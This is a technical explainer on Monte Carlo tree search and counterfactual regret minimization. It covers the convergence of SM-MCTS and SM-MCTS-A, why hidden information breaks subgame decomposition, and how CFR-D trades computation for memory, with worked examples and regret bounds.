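In a single matrix game, low regret for both players is enough for an approximate equilibrium, but in a tree, low regret at every position is not. Kovařík and Lisý prove this in Theorem 4.1 with a game and a rule whose average regret goes to zero against every opponent. When SM-MCTS uses this rule in this game, its average strategies almost surely converge to a point outside the set of 1/5-Nash equilibria.

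In their example, player 1 chooses at the top between a sure payoff of 0 and matching pennies, which is worth 1/2, so player 1 should always choose matching pennies. Suppose player 1 repeats a four-round pattern at the top: matching pennies, sure 0, sure 0, matching pennies. Whenever play reaches matching pennies, the players follow their own sequence there.

| Round | Player 1's choice at the top | Play in matching pennies | Payoff | What matching pennies would have paid |
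|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | matching pennies | heads, heads | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | sure 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | sure 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | matching pennies | heads, tails | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | matching pennies | tails, tails | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | sure 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | sure 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | matching pennies | tails, heads | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters most. Nothing changes in matching pennies while nobody plays it, so the next pair of moves stays the same until player 1 returns. After round 1 the next pair is a mismatch, and it remains the next pair in rounds 2, 3 and 4. Each 0 therefore counts for three rounds and each 1 for only one, so matching pennies looks worth 1/4.

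Player 1 earns 2 over the eight rounds and, according to the last column, would also have earned 2 by choosing matching pennies every time, so there is no regret at the top level. There is also no regret within matching pennies, because player 1 earns 2 over the four visits and would have earned the same by always choosing heads or always choosing tails. The same is true for player 2.

The average strategies are nevertheless poor. Player 1 chooses matching pennies half the time and both players mix evenly there, so player 1 gets 1/4 on average. Always choosing matching pennies would give player 1 1/2. The regret calculation goes wrong because it changes player 1's choice in only one round at a time. If player 1 had chosen matching pennies in every round, the sequence of plays there would have advanced each time, giving payoffs of 1, 0, 1, 0.

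A fixed pattern is not a regret minimizer, because an opponent who knew the pattern could exploit it. Kovařík and Lisý therefore have the players monitor each other. In a small fraction ε of the rounds, a player makes the opposite of the prescribed move and checks whether the payoff fits the pattern. If the estimated rate of violations is about to exceed 2ε, the player switches to an ordinary regret minimizer for a while and then tries the pattern again. A player who follows these rules has low regret against any opponent, but two such players eventually settle into the pattern permanently. Running the rules with ever smaller ε over ever longer periods brings the regret to zero without changing the bad outcome.

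Nobody would use such rules to play a game, but the example shows that a proof of convergence for SM-MCTS has to assume more than low regret.

### Why CFR escapes

In CFR, a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the local regrets. Here the local regrets are all zero but player 1's overall regret is 1/4 per round, so no such inequality can hold for SM-MCTS.

CFR, by contrast, evaluates every position in every round, including those the players currently avoid. Suppose the sequence in the table occurred under CFR, and the players in matching pennies kept playing their next pair of moves while player 1 stayed away. Over eight rounds, player 1 would get a total of only 2 in matching pennies, whereas always playing heads or always playing tails would have given 4. That is a regret of 1/4 per round in matching pennies itself, and a regret minimizer there would prevent this from continuing.

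Visiting every position takes a lot of computation, so sampled versions of CFR visit only some of them and scale up each payoff to make up for the rest. This also avoids the problem in the example. But the scaling factors grow exponentially with depth, which makes the estimates noisy. If a program draws its games from the players' current mixtures, and a player chooses evenly among three actions at each of five levels, a payoff at the fifth level is multiplied by 243. SM-MCTS multiplies it only by 3, because it ignores how likely the player was to reach the position. According to Kovařík and Lisý, a sampled version of CFR converges fastest among the sampling methods in small games but often plays worse than SM-MCTS in larger ones.

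### Passing up averages

The simplest fix is for each position to return its average payoff so far, instead of the latest payoff, to the minimizers one level up. SM-MCTS-A does this by storing the number of visits to each position and the total payoff from those visits.

In the example, the averages from matching pennies after each visit are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, and settle at 1/2. If player 1 followed the same pattern at the top, the observed payoffs over eight rounds would total 2⅔, while always choosing matching pennies would appear to earn 4⅔. The regret is now 1/4 per round, which is correct, so a regret minimizer at the top will stop choosing the sure 0.

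*Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues, 2013) gave the first proof that a search of this kind converges. In that version, each level passes up averages of the averages it has received. SM-MCTS-A uses the averages only for learning and also passes up the latest payoff, so every position averages real outcomes. It is closer to the ordinary search and converges faster in practice.

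The convergence theorem assumes that the minimizers have a long-run average regret of at most ε and explore enough to try every pair of actions infinitely often. In a game with D levels, the average strategies then almost surely get arbitrarily close to a 2D(D+1)ε-Nash equilibrium, and the same bound holds from every position in the game.

Most of ε comes from exploration, since choosing at random in a fraction γ of the rounds can add up to γ to the average regret. If the exploration rate instead falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of visits, the added average regret goes to zero. Both players still explore at the same time with probability at least 1/t, and the sum of these probabilities is infinite, so they keep trying every pair of actions. With ε = 0, the search converges to an exact equilibrium.

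### Where the quadratic comes from

Let v be the true value of a position with d levels left, counting the position itself. The proof first bounds how much the averages can differ from the true values.

At the lowest level, d = 1 and the payoffs are exact. Whatever player 2 did, some fixed action would have earned player 1 at least v on average, and player 1 falls short of that by at most ε. So player 1's average payoff is at least v − ε and, by the same argument for player 2, at most v + ε. One level up, the payoffs the minimizers receive can be wrong by up to ε. The best fixed action may appear to earn only v − ε, and player 1 may fall short of that by another ε, so the average can be off by 2ε. Each level adds another ε, so with d levels left the average is within dε of v.

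The next step is to find out how much a player's average mixture at one position can lose, supposing for the moment that play below is perfect. Let player 1 reply as well as possible to player 2's average mixture. Three errors can add up in player 1's favor:

- player 1's average payoff may exceed v by dε;
- the best action may have appeared to earn ε more than that average;
- the averages from below may have understated this action by (d − 1)ε.

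Together these come to 2dε. In the whole game, player 1 can collect such a gain at every level, from 2Dε at the top to 2ε at the bottom, and the total is

2ε × (D + (D − 1) + … + 1) = D(D + 1)ε

Player 2's strategy therefore concedes at most D(D + 1)ε more than the value of the game, and player 1's strategy falls short of the value by at most the same amount. A player who deviates can gain at most the sum of these two amounts, 2D(D + 1)ε.

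For five levels and ε = 0.01, the possible losses per level are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. These sum to 0.3, so each player's strategy can be 0.3 away from the value, and a deviating player could gain up to 0.6 on a payoff scale of 1. The estimated value has a much tighter bound, because the average payoff at the top is within 0.05 of the true value.

If the same minimizers instead finished each level before the next one began, an average regret of 0.01 would make the pair of strategies at every position 0.02-Nash. By the additive rule, the strategies for the whole game would then be 0.10-Nash. The guarantee for learning at all levels together is therefore worse by a factor of D + 1, which is six here.

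The additive rule depends on each subgame passing up the value that its own pair of strategies earns. SM-MCTS-A instead passes up an average over past rounds, and the average strategies may earn something different when they play each other. The proof can only show that this number is near the true value, within a tolerance that grows by ε at each level. The bound then adds the errors of all lower levels again at each level, although the deviating player's gains there have already been counted.

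The guarantee also doesn't bound how long the search takes to get this close. A 2015 version of Kovařík and Lisý's paper included a formula for the number of rounds. With five levels, three actions per player, and both ε and the exploration rate at 0.01, the formula multiplies the time that a single minimizer needs by more than 10^37. Even then, the guarantee is only a 1.2-Nash equilibrium, which any strategies satisfy when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The published version drops the formula and lists finding a useful bound on the speed of convergence as an open problem.

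### How bad can it really get?

Some growth with depth is unavoidable, as it is for the additive rule. Kovařík and Lisý show this with a similar one-player chain of decisions that adds an option with payoff 0 at each decision. Continuing to the end gives a payoff of 1.

Suppose an Exp3 player faces D = 5 decisions in sequence and explores in γ = 6% of rounds. The last decision offers only 1 and 0, and exploration leads to the 0 in 3% of rounds, so the player earns 0.97 there. Each earlier decision offers stopping, continuing and a third option that pays 0. If stopping at the fourth decision pays 0.971, the player learns to stop there but earns only about 0.952 because of exploration. If stopping at each of the first three decisions also pays just above what continuing has come to be worth, the player earns about 0.897 at the first decision. The loss is about 0.10, or D × γ/3.

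Removing the exploration afterwards hardly helps. The player then stops at the first decision and gets 0.915, because exploration had already distorted the values behind this choice. SM-MCTS and SM-MCTS-A behave alike in this game.

With less standard regret minimizers, Kovařík and Lisý found games in which the result is only a 3Dε-Nash equilibrium, or 2Dε after removing exploration. They suspect these figures are the true worst case but could not prove it. For five levels and ε = 0.01, the worst case would then be 0.15 instead of 0.6.

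### Requiring unbiased payoffs

The other repair leaves SM-MCTS unchanged and restricts the regret minimizers. The restriction compares two averages of the payoffs returned from the position below each pair of actions. One is the ordinary average. The other weights each payoff by the number of rounds in which it was next in line and the opponent chose the matching action. In the example, the payoffs are 1, 0, 1, 0 and the weights are 1, 3, 1, 3, so the ordinary average is 1/2 and the weighted average is 1/4. A regret minimizer has ε-unbiased payoff observations if, in every game, the two averages eventually differ by at most ε.

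With this property, SM-MCTS converges to within (12(2^D − 1) − 8D)ε of an equilibrium. The proof resembles the one for SM-MCTS-A, but an error of cε from below now becomes 2(c + 1)ε one level up, so the error roughly doubles at each level. For five levels and ε = 0.01, the bound is 3.32, which is uninformative because it exceeds the payoff range of 1.

A more serious problem is that Kovařík and Lisý could not prove that regret matching or Exp3 has the property. The property does hold if both players draw their actions independently from fixed mixtures, because the weights are then unrelated to the payoffs. They conjecture that it also holds for minimizers whose mixtures change slowly enough.

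They therefore measured the gap between the two averages at the top of four kinds of games, with 50 runs for each setting. The gap always went to zero, generally faster with more exploration. Before then, the bias could be large. In a game where stopping early is tempting, it jumped whenever a neglected action proved better than the current favorite, because the payoffs for that action then improved just as their weights were falling. In a small version of the card game Goofspiel, with Exp3 and an exploration rate of 0.001, the gap was still at least 0.001 after a billion rounds for pairs of actions that both players chose almost only when exploring. Such pairs are so rare that they barely affect the proof. These results are good evidence for the games they tried, but the definition requires the property to hold in every game.

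### What the experiments found

In practice the searches come much closer to equilibrium than the bounds suggest. To find hard cases, Lisý and colleagues went through all games with two levels, two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 0.5 or 1, and picked those in which regret matching did worst after 1,000 rounds with 5% exploration. After a million rounds, player 1's exploitability in the two hardest games had fallen to 0.0119 and 0.0367. An optimal strategy with 5% random moves mixed in has exactly the same exploitability, so all the remaining exploitability came from the exploration.

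This suggests removing the random moves before using the strategy. If a player with three actions explores in 30% of rounds and plays the actions with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each frequency includes 0.1 from exploration. Subtracting it and rescaling gives about 0.71, 0.29 and 0. In a single matrix game, removing exploration halves the guaranteed limit on each player's exploitability, from 2γ to γ. Kovařík and Lisý saw a large enough benefit in their larger games that they recommend always removing it.

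They tested both searches on Goofspiel, the betting game Oshi-Zumo, random games and the game where the player is tempted to stop early. Most of these had five levels. With exploration removed, the searches often found an exact equilibrium even when 40% of the moves during learning were random. Where the equilibrium required uneven mixtures, the remaining error grew with both depth and exploration, but the two players' combined shortfall always stayed below 2γ times the largest payoff. The corresponding bound for SM-MCTS-A with five levels is 60ε, so if ε is about as large as γ, the measured error was at least thirty times smaller.

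SM-MCTS and SM-MCTS-A ended up equally close to equilibrium, but the averaging usually slowed the search down. With Exp3, in the game where the player is tempted to stop, SM-MCTS-A sometimes needed ten times as many rounds, while with regret matching the difference was much smaller. Lisý and colleagues also searched for games in which passing up averages was better, but found none where the advantage held up over enough runs. Kovařík and Lisý therefore recommend plain SM-MCTS for practical use, even though only SM-MCTS-A has an unconditional guarantee.

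Some later work still uses averages. Becker and Sunberg build on SM-MCTS-A because its convergence theorem covers the whole tree, and they replace the random play at the end of each pass with a learned estimate of the position's value. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026) describes a search for two opposing teams that applies regret matching at each position to a matrix of estimated payoffs, with one entry for each pair of team actions.

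## Why does hidden information break the simple recursion?

The recursion works because both players always know which position they have reached, so a solver can treat that position as a separate game and pass its value up the tree. Rock-paper-scissors shows what happens when one player doesn't know. Suppose player 1 chooses first and writes the choice down out of player 2's sight, and then player 2 chooses. This is strategically the same as choosing simultaneously, but the game tree now has two levels, and a program can try to solve the second level separately.

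### Rock-paper-scissors in two pieces

*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) uses this cut as its running example. The trunk contains player 1's choice, and the subgame contains the three positions that can follow it. Player 2 makes one decision for all three.

Suppose player 1's strategy in the trunk is already correct, playing each move with probability one third. Every reply to this mixture earns 0, so a solver may return "always rock" for player 2. This is an exact solution of the subgame and has the correct value, since player 2 cannot do better and player 1 has no moves left. But in the whole game, player 1 can switch to paper and win 1 every time.

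The additive rule does not apply with hidden information. In its proof, a player could deviate at the top, but this changed only how often play reached each subgame, so the solver's strategies remained good in all of them. Here the deviation changes the subgame itself. For example, "always rock" is a best reply when player 1 mixes the three positions equally, but the worst possible reply when player 1 always chooses paper.

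Some solvers would avoid the mistake by luck. Regret matching starts with the equal mixture and stays there because no reply adds any regret. But the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, stops at a corner of the set of mixtures, which here is a single move.

The earlier recursion kept both players' moves together in one matrix, and a program could handle rock-paper-scissors the same way. That does not work in poker, where the players' cards usually stay private until the end of the hand, so at least one player is unsure of the position wherever a program cuts the tree.

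### When the stakes double on scissors

A variant of the game causes trouble even for the value. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* introduced it in 2018, and Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, use it to motivate ReBeL, their game-playing program. The winner gets 2 instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. Player 1's payoffs are:

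| Player 1's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium both players choose rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2, and the game is worth 0. A chess program would look one move ahead and replace each of the three resulting positions with its equilibrium value. All three values are 0, so every mixture looks equally good to player 1, and the search cannot identify the equilibrium mixture.

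The zeros are correct only if player 1 uses that mixture. If player 1 plays all three moves equally often, player 2's best reply is rock, which earns 1/3 on average. If player 1 plays rock and paper half the time each, player 2's best reply is paper, which earns 1/2 on average. The rules of the subgame are the same in each case, but its solution and value depend on the mixture player 1 used to reach it.

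### Subgames, public states and ranges

Without hidden information, a subgame is everything below one position. In rock-paper-scissors, the part of the tree below player 1's rock does not qualify, because player 2 cannot tell that position from the ones after paper and scissors. Burch and colleagues therefore define a subgame as a set of positions that includes, for each position in it, everything that can follow and every position that at least one player cannot distinguish from it.

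The second condition also has to cover the player who is not about to move, so information sets must be defined for that player too. Two positions are in the same information set for a player if that player has seen and done the same things on the way to both. At the root of the rock-paper-scissors subgame, player 2 has one information set and player 1, who remembers the choice, has three.

In most games, one can identify the subgames from public events. A public state consists of all positions consistent with the information all players share. In an example from Brown and colleagues, two players each roll two dice and show one. Player 2 sees three of the four dice and so has six positions to consider. The public state has 36, because the two open dice do not rule out any combination of the hidden ones.

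Player 2 needs more than those six positions, because player 1's bids depend on what player 1 thinks player 2 might hold, including numbers that player 2 knows to be wrong. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that nothing smaller than a public state is enough in general, though particular games may need less. For any trunk, and any two positions in one of the public states below it, there is a continuation in which the value of one position depends on whether the other has any chance of occurring.

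The solver also needs the probability of each position. A player's range at a public state lists, for every private holding, the probability that the player's own moves lead there with that holding. In the one-card game from the beginning, player 1 bets every ace and bluffs with one king in three, so the range after a bet is 1 for the ace and 1/3 for the king. Since aces and kings are dealt equally often, 3/4 of the bets come from aces.

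A public belief state consists of a public state and both players' ranges. Brown and colleagues explain it with a game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards but cannot look at it. On each turn, a player announces the probabilities of folding, calling and raising for every possible card, and a referee who sees the player's card draws the action from the probabilities for that card. Everyone can then update the probabilities of both players' cards. Since neither player has private information, this is a game of perfect information, although each position includes 104 probabilities and each move consists of 156.

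In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a unique value, but a public state alone does not. If a share *a* of the bets in the one-card game come from aces, player 1 gets 1 when player 2 folds and 4*a* − 2 on average when player 2 calls. Player 2 chooses the response that gives player 1 less, so the subgame is worth 1 to player 1 if player 1 bluffs with one king in three, and 0 if player 1 bluffs with every king.

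### What the solver has to return

Given the ranges, the solver can compute this value, but the value alone does not help the players in the trunk improve. The table shows the subgame after a bet for three ways of playing the king. The last two columns give player 1's average payoff after betting each card.

| Bluffs with the king | Value of the subgame | Player 2's reply | Ace | King |
|---|---|---|---|---|
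| never | 1 | fold | 1 | 1 |
| one time in three | 1 | call with any probability *c* | 1 + *c* | 1 − 3*c* |
| always | 0 | call | 2 | −2 |

Folding the king costs player 1 the ante of 1. In the first row a bluff would earn 1 instead, so player 1 should start bluffing. In the last row a bluff loses 2, so player 1 should bluff less. The value of the subgame is 1 in both of the first two rows and does not show whether to bluff more or less. Kovařík and colleagues make the same point with a black box that returns the correct value of the whole game for any trunk strategy. Its equilibria are correct, but the black box contains no information about individual branches, so a search algorithm cannot use it to find them.

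The inner solver therefore takes both players' ranges and returns a counterfactual value for every information set at the root of the subgame. Here the counterfactual values are half the figures in the last two columns, because chance deals each card with probability 1/2. Returning values for information sets instead of single positions also keeps the output small. In Texas Hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible two-card hands, so the solver returns 2 × 1,326 values instead of one for each of the roughly 1.6 million possible pairs of hands.

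The list must include information sets that the player currently never reaches, since a wrong value there, such as −2 for the king in the first row, would keep player 1 from ever trying a bluff. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate how severe this error can be with a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins 1 for a match and loses 1 otherwise, except that a match on heads pays slightly more. Afterwards player 1 may give away 1,000, which no sensible player would do. Their solver returns correct values for the moves player 1 currently uses, but its values for all other moves are calculated as if player 1 would then give away the 1,000.

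Both players start with equal mixtures. Because of the bonus, CFR then moves player 1 to heads and player 2 to tails. Player 1 now loses 1 every round and could win by switching to tails, but the solver's value for tails is −999. Neither player switches, and the average strategies converge to heads against tails. This result is far from equilibrium, even though the solver's values give the correct total for every trunk strategy.

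One way to prevent this is to solve the subgame and then replace the play of every unreached holding with its best reply. Running CFR in the subgame does this automatically, as long as the program stores the two players' ranges separately. If it multiplies them into one probability per position, every position that includes a holding with range 0 gets probability 0, which erases the opponent's range against that holding.

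### Values as slopes

The value of the subgame is closely connected to the values of the individual holdings. In the one-card game, suppose player 1 always bluffs, so the fraction *a* of bets that come from aces is 1/2. Near *a* = 1/2, the value of the subgame is the straight line 4*a* − 2. Extending this line to *a* = 1, where all bets come from aces, gives 2, and extending it to *a* = 0 gives −2. These are the values of the ace and the king in the last row of the table.

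Theorem 1 of Brown and colleagues states this for any two-player zero-sum game. Let V be player 1's value of the public belief state β, and let *g* be the slope of V as player 1's beliefs change, with a separate component for each holding. Then

value of holding *s* = V(β) + component of *g* for *s*

The theorem requires V to be defined for lists of weights that do not add up to 1, so Brown and colleagues define it for those lists by rescaling the weights. In the example, V is 0 and the two components are 2 and −2.

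If player 2's strategy is fixed, each of player 1's holdings has its own best reply and payoff, and neither depends on how likely that holding is. Player 1's overall payoff is the average of these payoffs weighted by the beliefs, so its graph is a straight line (or a plane, with more holdings). Player 2 chooses the strategy whose line is lowest at the current beliefs. V is therefore the lower edge of a collection of lines, which makes it concave. The line for player 2's equilibrium strategy touches V at the current beliefs, and its height at each corner, where player 1 is certain to have a particular holding, is the value of that holding.

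A program that knows V for all beliefs can in principle recover the value of every holding. ReBeL instead trains a neural network to estimate those values directly.

V has a kink at *a* = 3/4, where the flat line for folding meets the steep line for calling. Every line through the kink with a slope between 0 and 4 touches V from above, and each corresponds to a different calling probability *c*. So the values of the holdings are not unique there, as the middle row of the table shows. All of these calling probabilities are equally good inside the subgame, but only *c* = 2/3 makes a bluff with the king worth −1, the same as folding it. If player 2 always folds, player 1 can bet every hand and win 1 each time, which is three times the value of the game.

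### Two separate failures

In *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) separate two problems that occur together in these examples. The first, which they call backward dependence, is that the subgame's answer depends on the strategies above it. Passing the ranges down deals with this, but the program must re-solve the subgame whenever the ranges change, as the algorithm CFR-D does.

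The second, non-correspondence, remains even when the ranges are exactly right. Strategies that are equally good inside the subgame can perform very differently in the whole game. The referee's game does not remove this problem. It has the same values as the original game, but its equilibria may not be equilibria of the original. Brown and colleagues call the two games strategically identical, assuming that the players know each other's strategies. In doubled-scissors, once player 1 has announced 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, player 2 loses nothing by always choosing paper, because player 1 cannot change the mixture without announcing the change. In the original game, player 1 can secretly switch to scissors and win 2 every time, the largest possible loss for player 2. Sokota and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the announced game can be as exploitable as any strategy in the original game.

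They also tested this by solving the announced version of doubled-scissors numerically. Exploitability fell towards zero in the announced game, but the same strategies remained highly exploitable in the original. When they added a bonus for random play, which makes the equilibrium unique, and gradually reduced it, exploitability fell to zero in both games. Non-correspondence does no harm in a game where the players share the same payoff, because no player wants to punish a careless reply.

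A more accurate trunk does not help either. Brown and colleagues consider a program that has computed player 1's probabilities in doubled-scissors as 0.4001 for rock, 0.3999 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. Player 2's best replies are rock and paper, each worth 0.0001, so the solver may return "always paper", which loses 2 if player 1 switches to scissors. If the probabilities were exactly 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, regret matching would leave player 2 choosing each move with equal probability, and player 1 could win an average of 1/3 per game by always choosing rock.

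The information needed to choose among the tied answers may lie outside the subgame. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) gives an example in which player 1 sees a coin toss and either sells the coin or lets player 2 guess how it landed. A correct guess costs player 1 a dollar, and a wrong one earns player 1 a dollar. Selling is worth 50 cents if the coin shows heads and −50 cents if it shows tails. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time, because player 1 then earns the same on average from selling as from letting player 2 guess, whichever side the coin shows. If the selling prices are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time. In both versions player 1 can let player 2 guess equally often with heads and tails, so player 2 faces a fair coin and every guess earns 0 on average. The subgame and the ranges are identical,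 but the correct answer depends on the selling prices, which are not part of the subgame. One fix is to give the solver the value that the opponent could already get with each holding, and require that the new strategy not let the opponent get more.

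## How does CFR-D solve a game while storing only its top?

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, about 500 times as many as heads-up limit hold'em. A team led by Jonathan Schaeffer solved checkers in 2007, but hold'em was still unsolved when Burch and colleagues presented their decomposition method. They attributed this mainly to memory requirements. A checkers program can solve one part of the game, keep its value and discard the moves, while the best methods for poker at the time had to store the complete strategy.

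CFR-D runs CFR only in the trunk. In every round, it calls an inner solver for each subgame and keeps only the values at the subgame's root.

```
CFR-D(game, number of rounds T, inner solver)
    set all regrets in the trunk to 0
    repeat T times:
        x, y = the players' regret-matching strategies in the trunk
        for each subgame G:
            ranges = probabilities with which x and y lead to G,
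                     for every private holding
            solution = inner solver(G, ranges)
            for each information set J at the root of G:
                v[J] = counterfactual value of J under the solution
                add v[J] to the running total for J
            delete solution
        carry the values v up through the trunk
        update the regrets at every trunk information set
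        add x and y to the running average of the trunk strategies
    return the average trunk strategies and the average root values
```

This works because the trunk's regret minimizers need only values, regardless of how the program computes them. Burch and colleagues took the idea from an earlier algorithm, CFR-BR, in which one player learns throughout the game while the other plays a best response in every subgame. In CFR-D, both players play best responses to each other in every subgame, so their strategies there form an equilibrium for the current ranges.

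### Four rounds of the one-card game

In the one-card game, let the trunk be player 1's choice between folding and betting, and let the subgame start after a bet. Player 2 then folds or calls, so the exact solution for any range is player 2's best reply. The table shows player 1's root values. Each is multiplied by the 1/2 probability that chance deals the card, and on the same scale folding a king is worth −1/2.

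| Round | Player 1 bluffs with the king | Player 2's reply | Root value, ace | Root value, king | Total regret for the king: bet, fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | call | 1 | −1 | −1/4, 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | fold | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | call | 1 | −1 | 5/8, 5/8 |
| 4 | 1/2 | call | 1 | −1 | 3/8, 7/8 |

In round 1 player 1 bets either card half the time. Half of the bets come from kings, so player 2 calls, and betting the king is worth −1. That is less than the −3/4 earned by player 1's mixture, so player 1 stops bluffing. Player 2 then folds to every bet, which makes a bluff worth 1/2, and player 1 starts bluffing again. After round 4 the bluffing rate is 3/10, just below the equilibrium rate of 1/3, and player 2 goes back to folding. (Player 1 always bets the ace from round 2 on.)

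Player 2 should call two bets in three. The solver never returns that strategy, but over many rounds player 2 calls in about two thirds of them, so the average root values approach 5/6 for the ace and −1/2 for the king. At those values a bluff is worth exactly as much as a fold, and the two values add up to 1/3, the value of the game. The program has deleted all of player 2's strategies, but a later computation can recover a good one from the two averages.

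### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose that in every round the inner solver leaves each player at most ε short of the best possible counterfactual value at every information set at the root of a subgame. Theorem 2 of Burch and colleagues then limits a player's total regret after T rounds:

total regret ≤ Δ × n × √(A × T) + T × N × ε

Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, n is the number of information sets in the trunk, A is the largest number of actions at any of them, and N is the number of information sets at the roots of the subgames.

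With Δ = 1, n = 10, A = 3, T = 30,000, N = 20 and ε = 0.001, the trunk contributes 10 × √90,000 = 3,000 to the regret limit and the subgames contribute 30,000 × 20 × 0.001 = 600. Dividing the total of 3,600 by 30,000 rounds gives an average regret of at most 0.12, of which 0.10 comes from the trunk. If this limit holds for both players, their average strategies have an exploitability of at most 0.12 and form a 0.24-Nash equilibrium.

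More rounds reduce only the trunk's share of the limit. The program needs about 333,000 rounds to bring the limit down to 0.05. No number of rounds can bring it below 0.02, because the inner solver may make the same error every time.

### The lemma behind the proof

The proof uses the same lemma that Zinkevich and colleagues used for CFR. The lemma concerns two kinds of regret at an information set I. The set's own regret R(I) is how much more the player would have earned by always taking the best single action at I, with all later play unchanged. Its full regret F(I) is the same quantity when the player can also change all of their own later play.

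After an action *a*, chance and the opponent may lead the player to several further information sets, which are the children of I under *a*. The counterfactual value of *a* is the sum of the children's counterfactual values, plus any payoffs from lines on which the player has no further decision. The children need no extra weights, because counterfactual values already include the probabilities of chance and the opponent and leave out the player's own. If the player switches to the best fixed plan below *a*, the total for *a* therefore rises by the sum of the children's full regrets. Taking the best action on both sides gives

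F(I) ≤ R(I) + max over *a* of [sum of F(J) over the children J under *a*]

F(I) ≤ R(I) + sum of F⁺(J) over all children J

where F⁺ means that negative regrets count as zero. This is necessary because a player who adapts well can do better than any fixed plan, which makes the regret negative. A negative regret after one action cannot make up for a positive regret after another. Burch and colleagues leave out this detail when they write the lemma down, but their theorem still holds, because the limits that they substitute for the regrets are never negative.

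The rest of the proof is by induction from the bottom of the trunk. If all the children of a trunk information set are subgame roots, each child has a full regret of at most Tε, since the player could have gained at most ε there in each round. Regret matching keeps the trunk set's own regret to at most Δ√(AT), so its full regret is at most Δ√(AT) plus Tε for each root set below it. Continuing up to the start of the game adds another Δ√(AT) for each trunk set. If the player's first decision depends on a dealt card, the player has several first information sets. *Modeling Other Players with Bayesian Beliefs for Games with Incomplete Information* (2024) handles this by adding an information set with a single action above them.

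That paper also includes the line with the maximum, which shows that N is larger than it needs to be. If ten of the 20 root sets in the example follow a bet and ten follow a check, a player's best plan can gain from errors in only ten of them, so the subgames contribute at most 0.01 instead of 0.02.

### Several levels

The inner solver may be another copy of CFR-D with its own solver, and the lemma shows how the errors then combine. For plain CFR, applying the lemma repeatedly down to the end of the game bounds the player's regret by the sum of the regrets at each of the player's own information sets, counting only positive values. CFR-D applies the lemma only down to the subgame roots and replaces all the terms below them with ε.

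When the inner solver is also CFR-D, each ε becomes the regrets at the information sets of the second trunk, averaged over the inner solver's rounds, plus an error for every root set one level further down. The opponent's regrets also count, because the inner solver returns average strategies, and a player may gain as much against these as both players' average regrets combined. In the simplest version of the bound, this doubling happens at every level, so errors at the third level count four times.

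Without hidden information, the error from each level counted only once, however many positions the level contained. Here, errors within a level also add up. This is less severe than it looks because ε is measured in counterfactual value. In Texas Hold'em, chance deals any particular hand with probability 1/1,326, so even a large mistake with that hand is a small error in counterfactual value.

### Why the solver must do well where nobody goes

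The theorem requires a shortfall of at most ε at every root information set, which an ε-Nash solution of the subgame does not guarantee. An ε-Nash solution limits only a player's average possible gain over the root sets, weighted by the player's own range. If the trunk strategy reaches a root set with probability 0.01, play there can fall short by 100ε and still meet this condition. If the probability is 0, any play is allowed there, including giving away the 1,000 in the matching-pennies example.

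The players' subgame strategies must therefore be counterfactual best responses to each other. This means each strategy maximizes counterfactual value at every information set, including those that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Burch and colleagues use the repair already mentioned, which replaces the play of unreached holdings with best replies.

*Time and Space*, Burch's 2017 doctoral thesis, applies the repair to every root set. The program first solves the subgame, then values each player's root sets using that player's best response to the opponent's strategy in the solution. This also handles root sets that a player reaches with small but nonzero probability.

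With this step, the player has no shortfall at any root set, and the term with N disappears from the regret. The solver's error reappears when the two players' regrets are added. In the proof that low regret leads to equilibrium, the players' average payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. Here each player's payoff also includes what that player could have gained inside the subgames, so the payoffs no longer cancel exactly. If every solution is an η-Nash pair for its ranges, the remainder is at most 2η for the two players together, since play reaches the subgames with a total probability of at most 1. The exploitability of the average strategies, including the parts the program has deleted, is then at most the average trunk regret plus η. With the numbers above and η = 0.001, this gives 0.101 instead of 0.12. The additive rule from games without hidden information therefore still holds,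 provided that the solver returns best-reply values and the trunk calls it again in every round.

### What the saved memory costs

A game with 20 binary choices in a row has about 2.1 million positions. Cutting it halfway down gives a trunk of 1,023 positions and 1,024 subgames of 2,047 positions each. A program that needs only the trunk and one subgame at a time stores about 3,000 positions, plus the root values. In general, the memory needed for a game with S positions is of order √S.

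CFR needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to reach an error of ε. CFR-D runs that many rounds on the trunk, and in each one it runs that many again on the subgames, so the total work is of order 1/ε⁴. Each further level of subgames reduces the memory but multiplies the work again. The table shows the orders of magnitude, without constant factors, for a game with 10^12 positions and an error of 0.01.

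| Levels | Positions in memory | Example | Passes through the bottom level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain CFR) | S | 10^12 | 1/ε² | 10^4 |
| 2 | S^(1/2) | 10^6 | 1/ε⁴ | 10^8 |
| 3 | S^(1/3) | 10^4 | 1/ε⁶ | 10^12 |

Storing the subgame solutions avoids this multiplication only in games without hidden information. In CFR-D the ranges change every round, so a stored solution becomes outdated. The program could start each solve from the previous round's solution, which is probably close to the new one. But it would then have to store a solution for every subgame, which would use the memory that CFR-D is meant to save.

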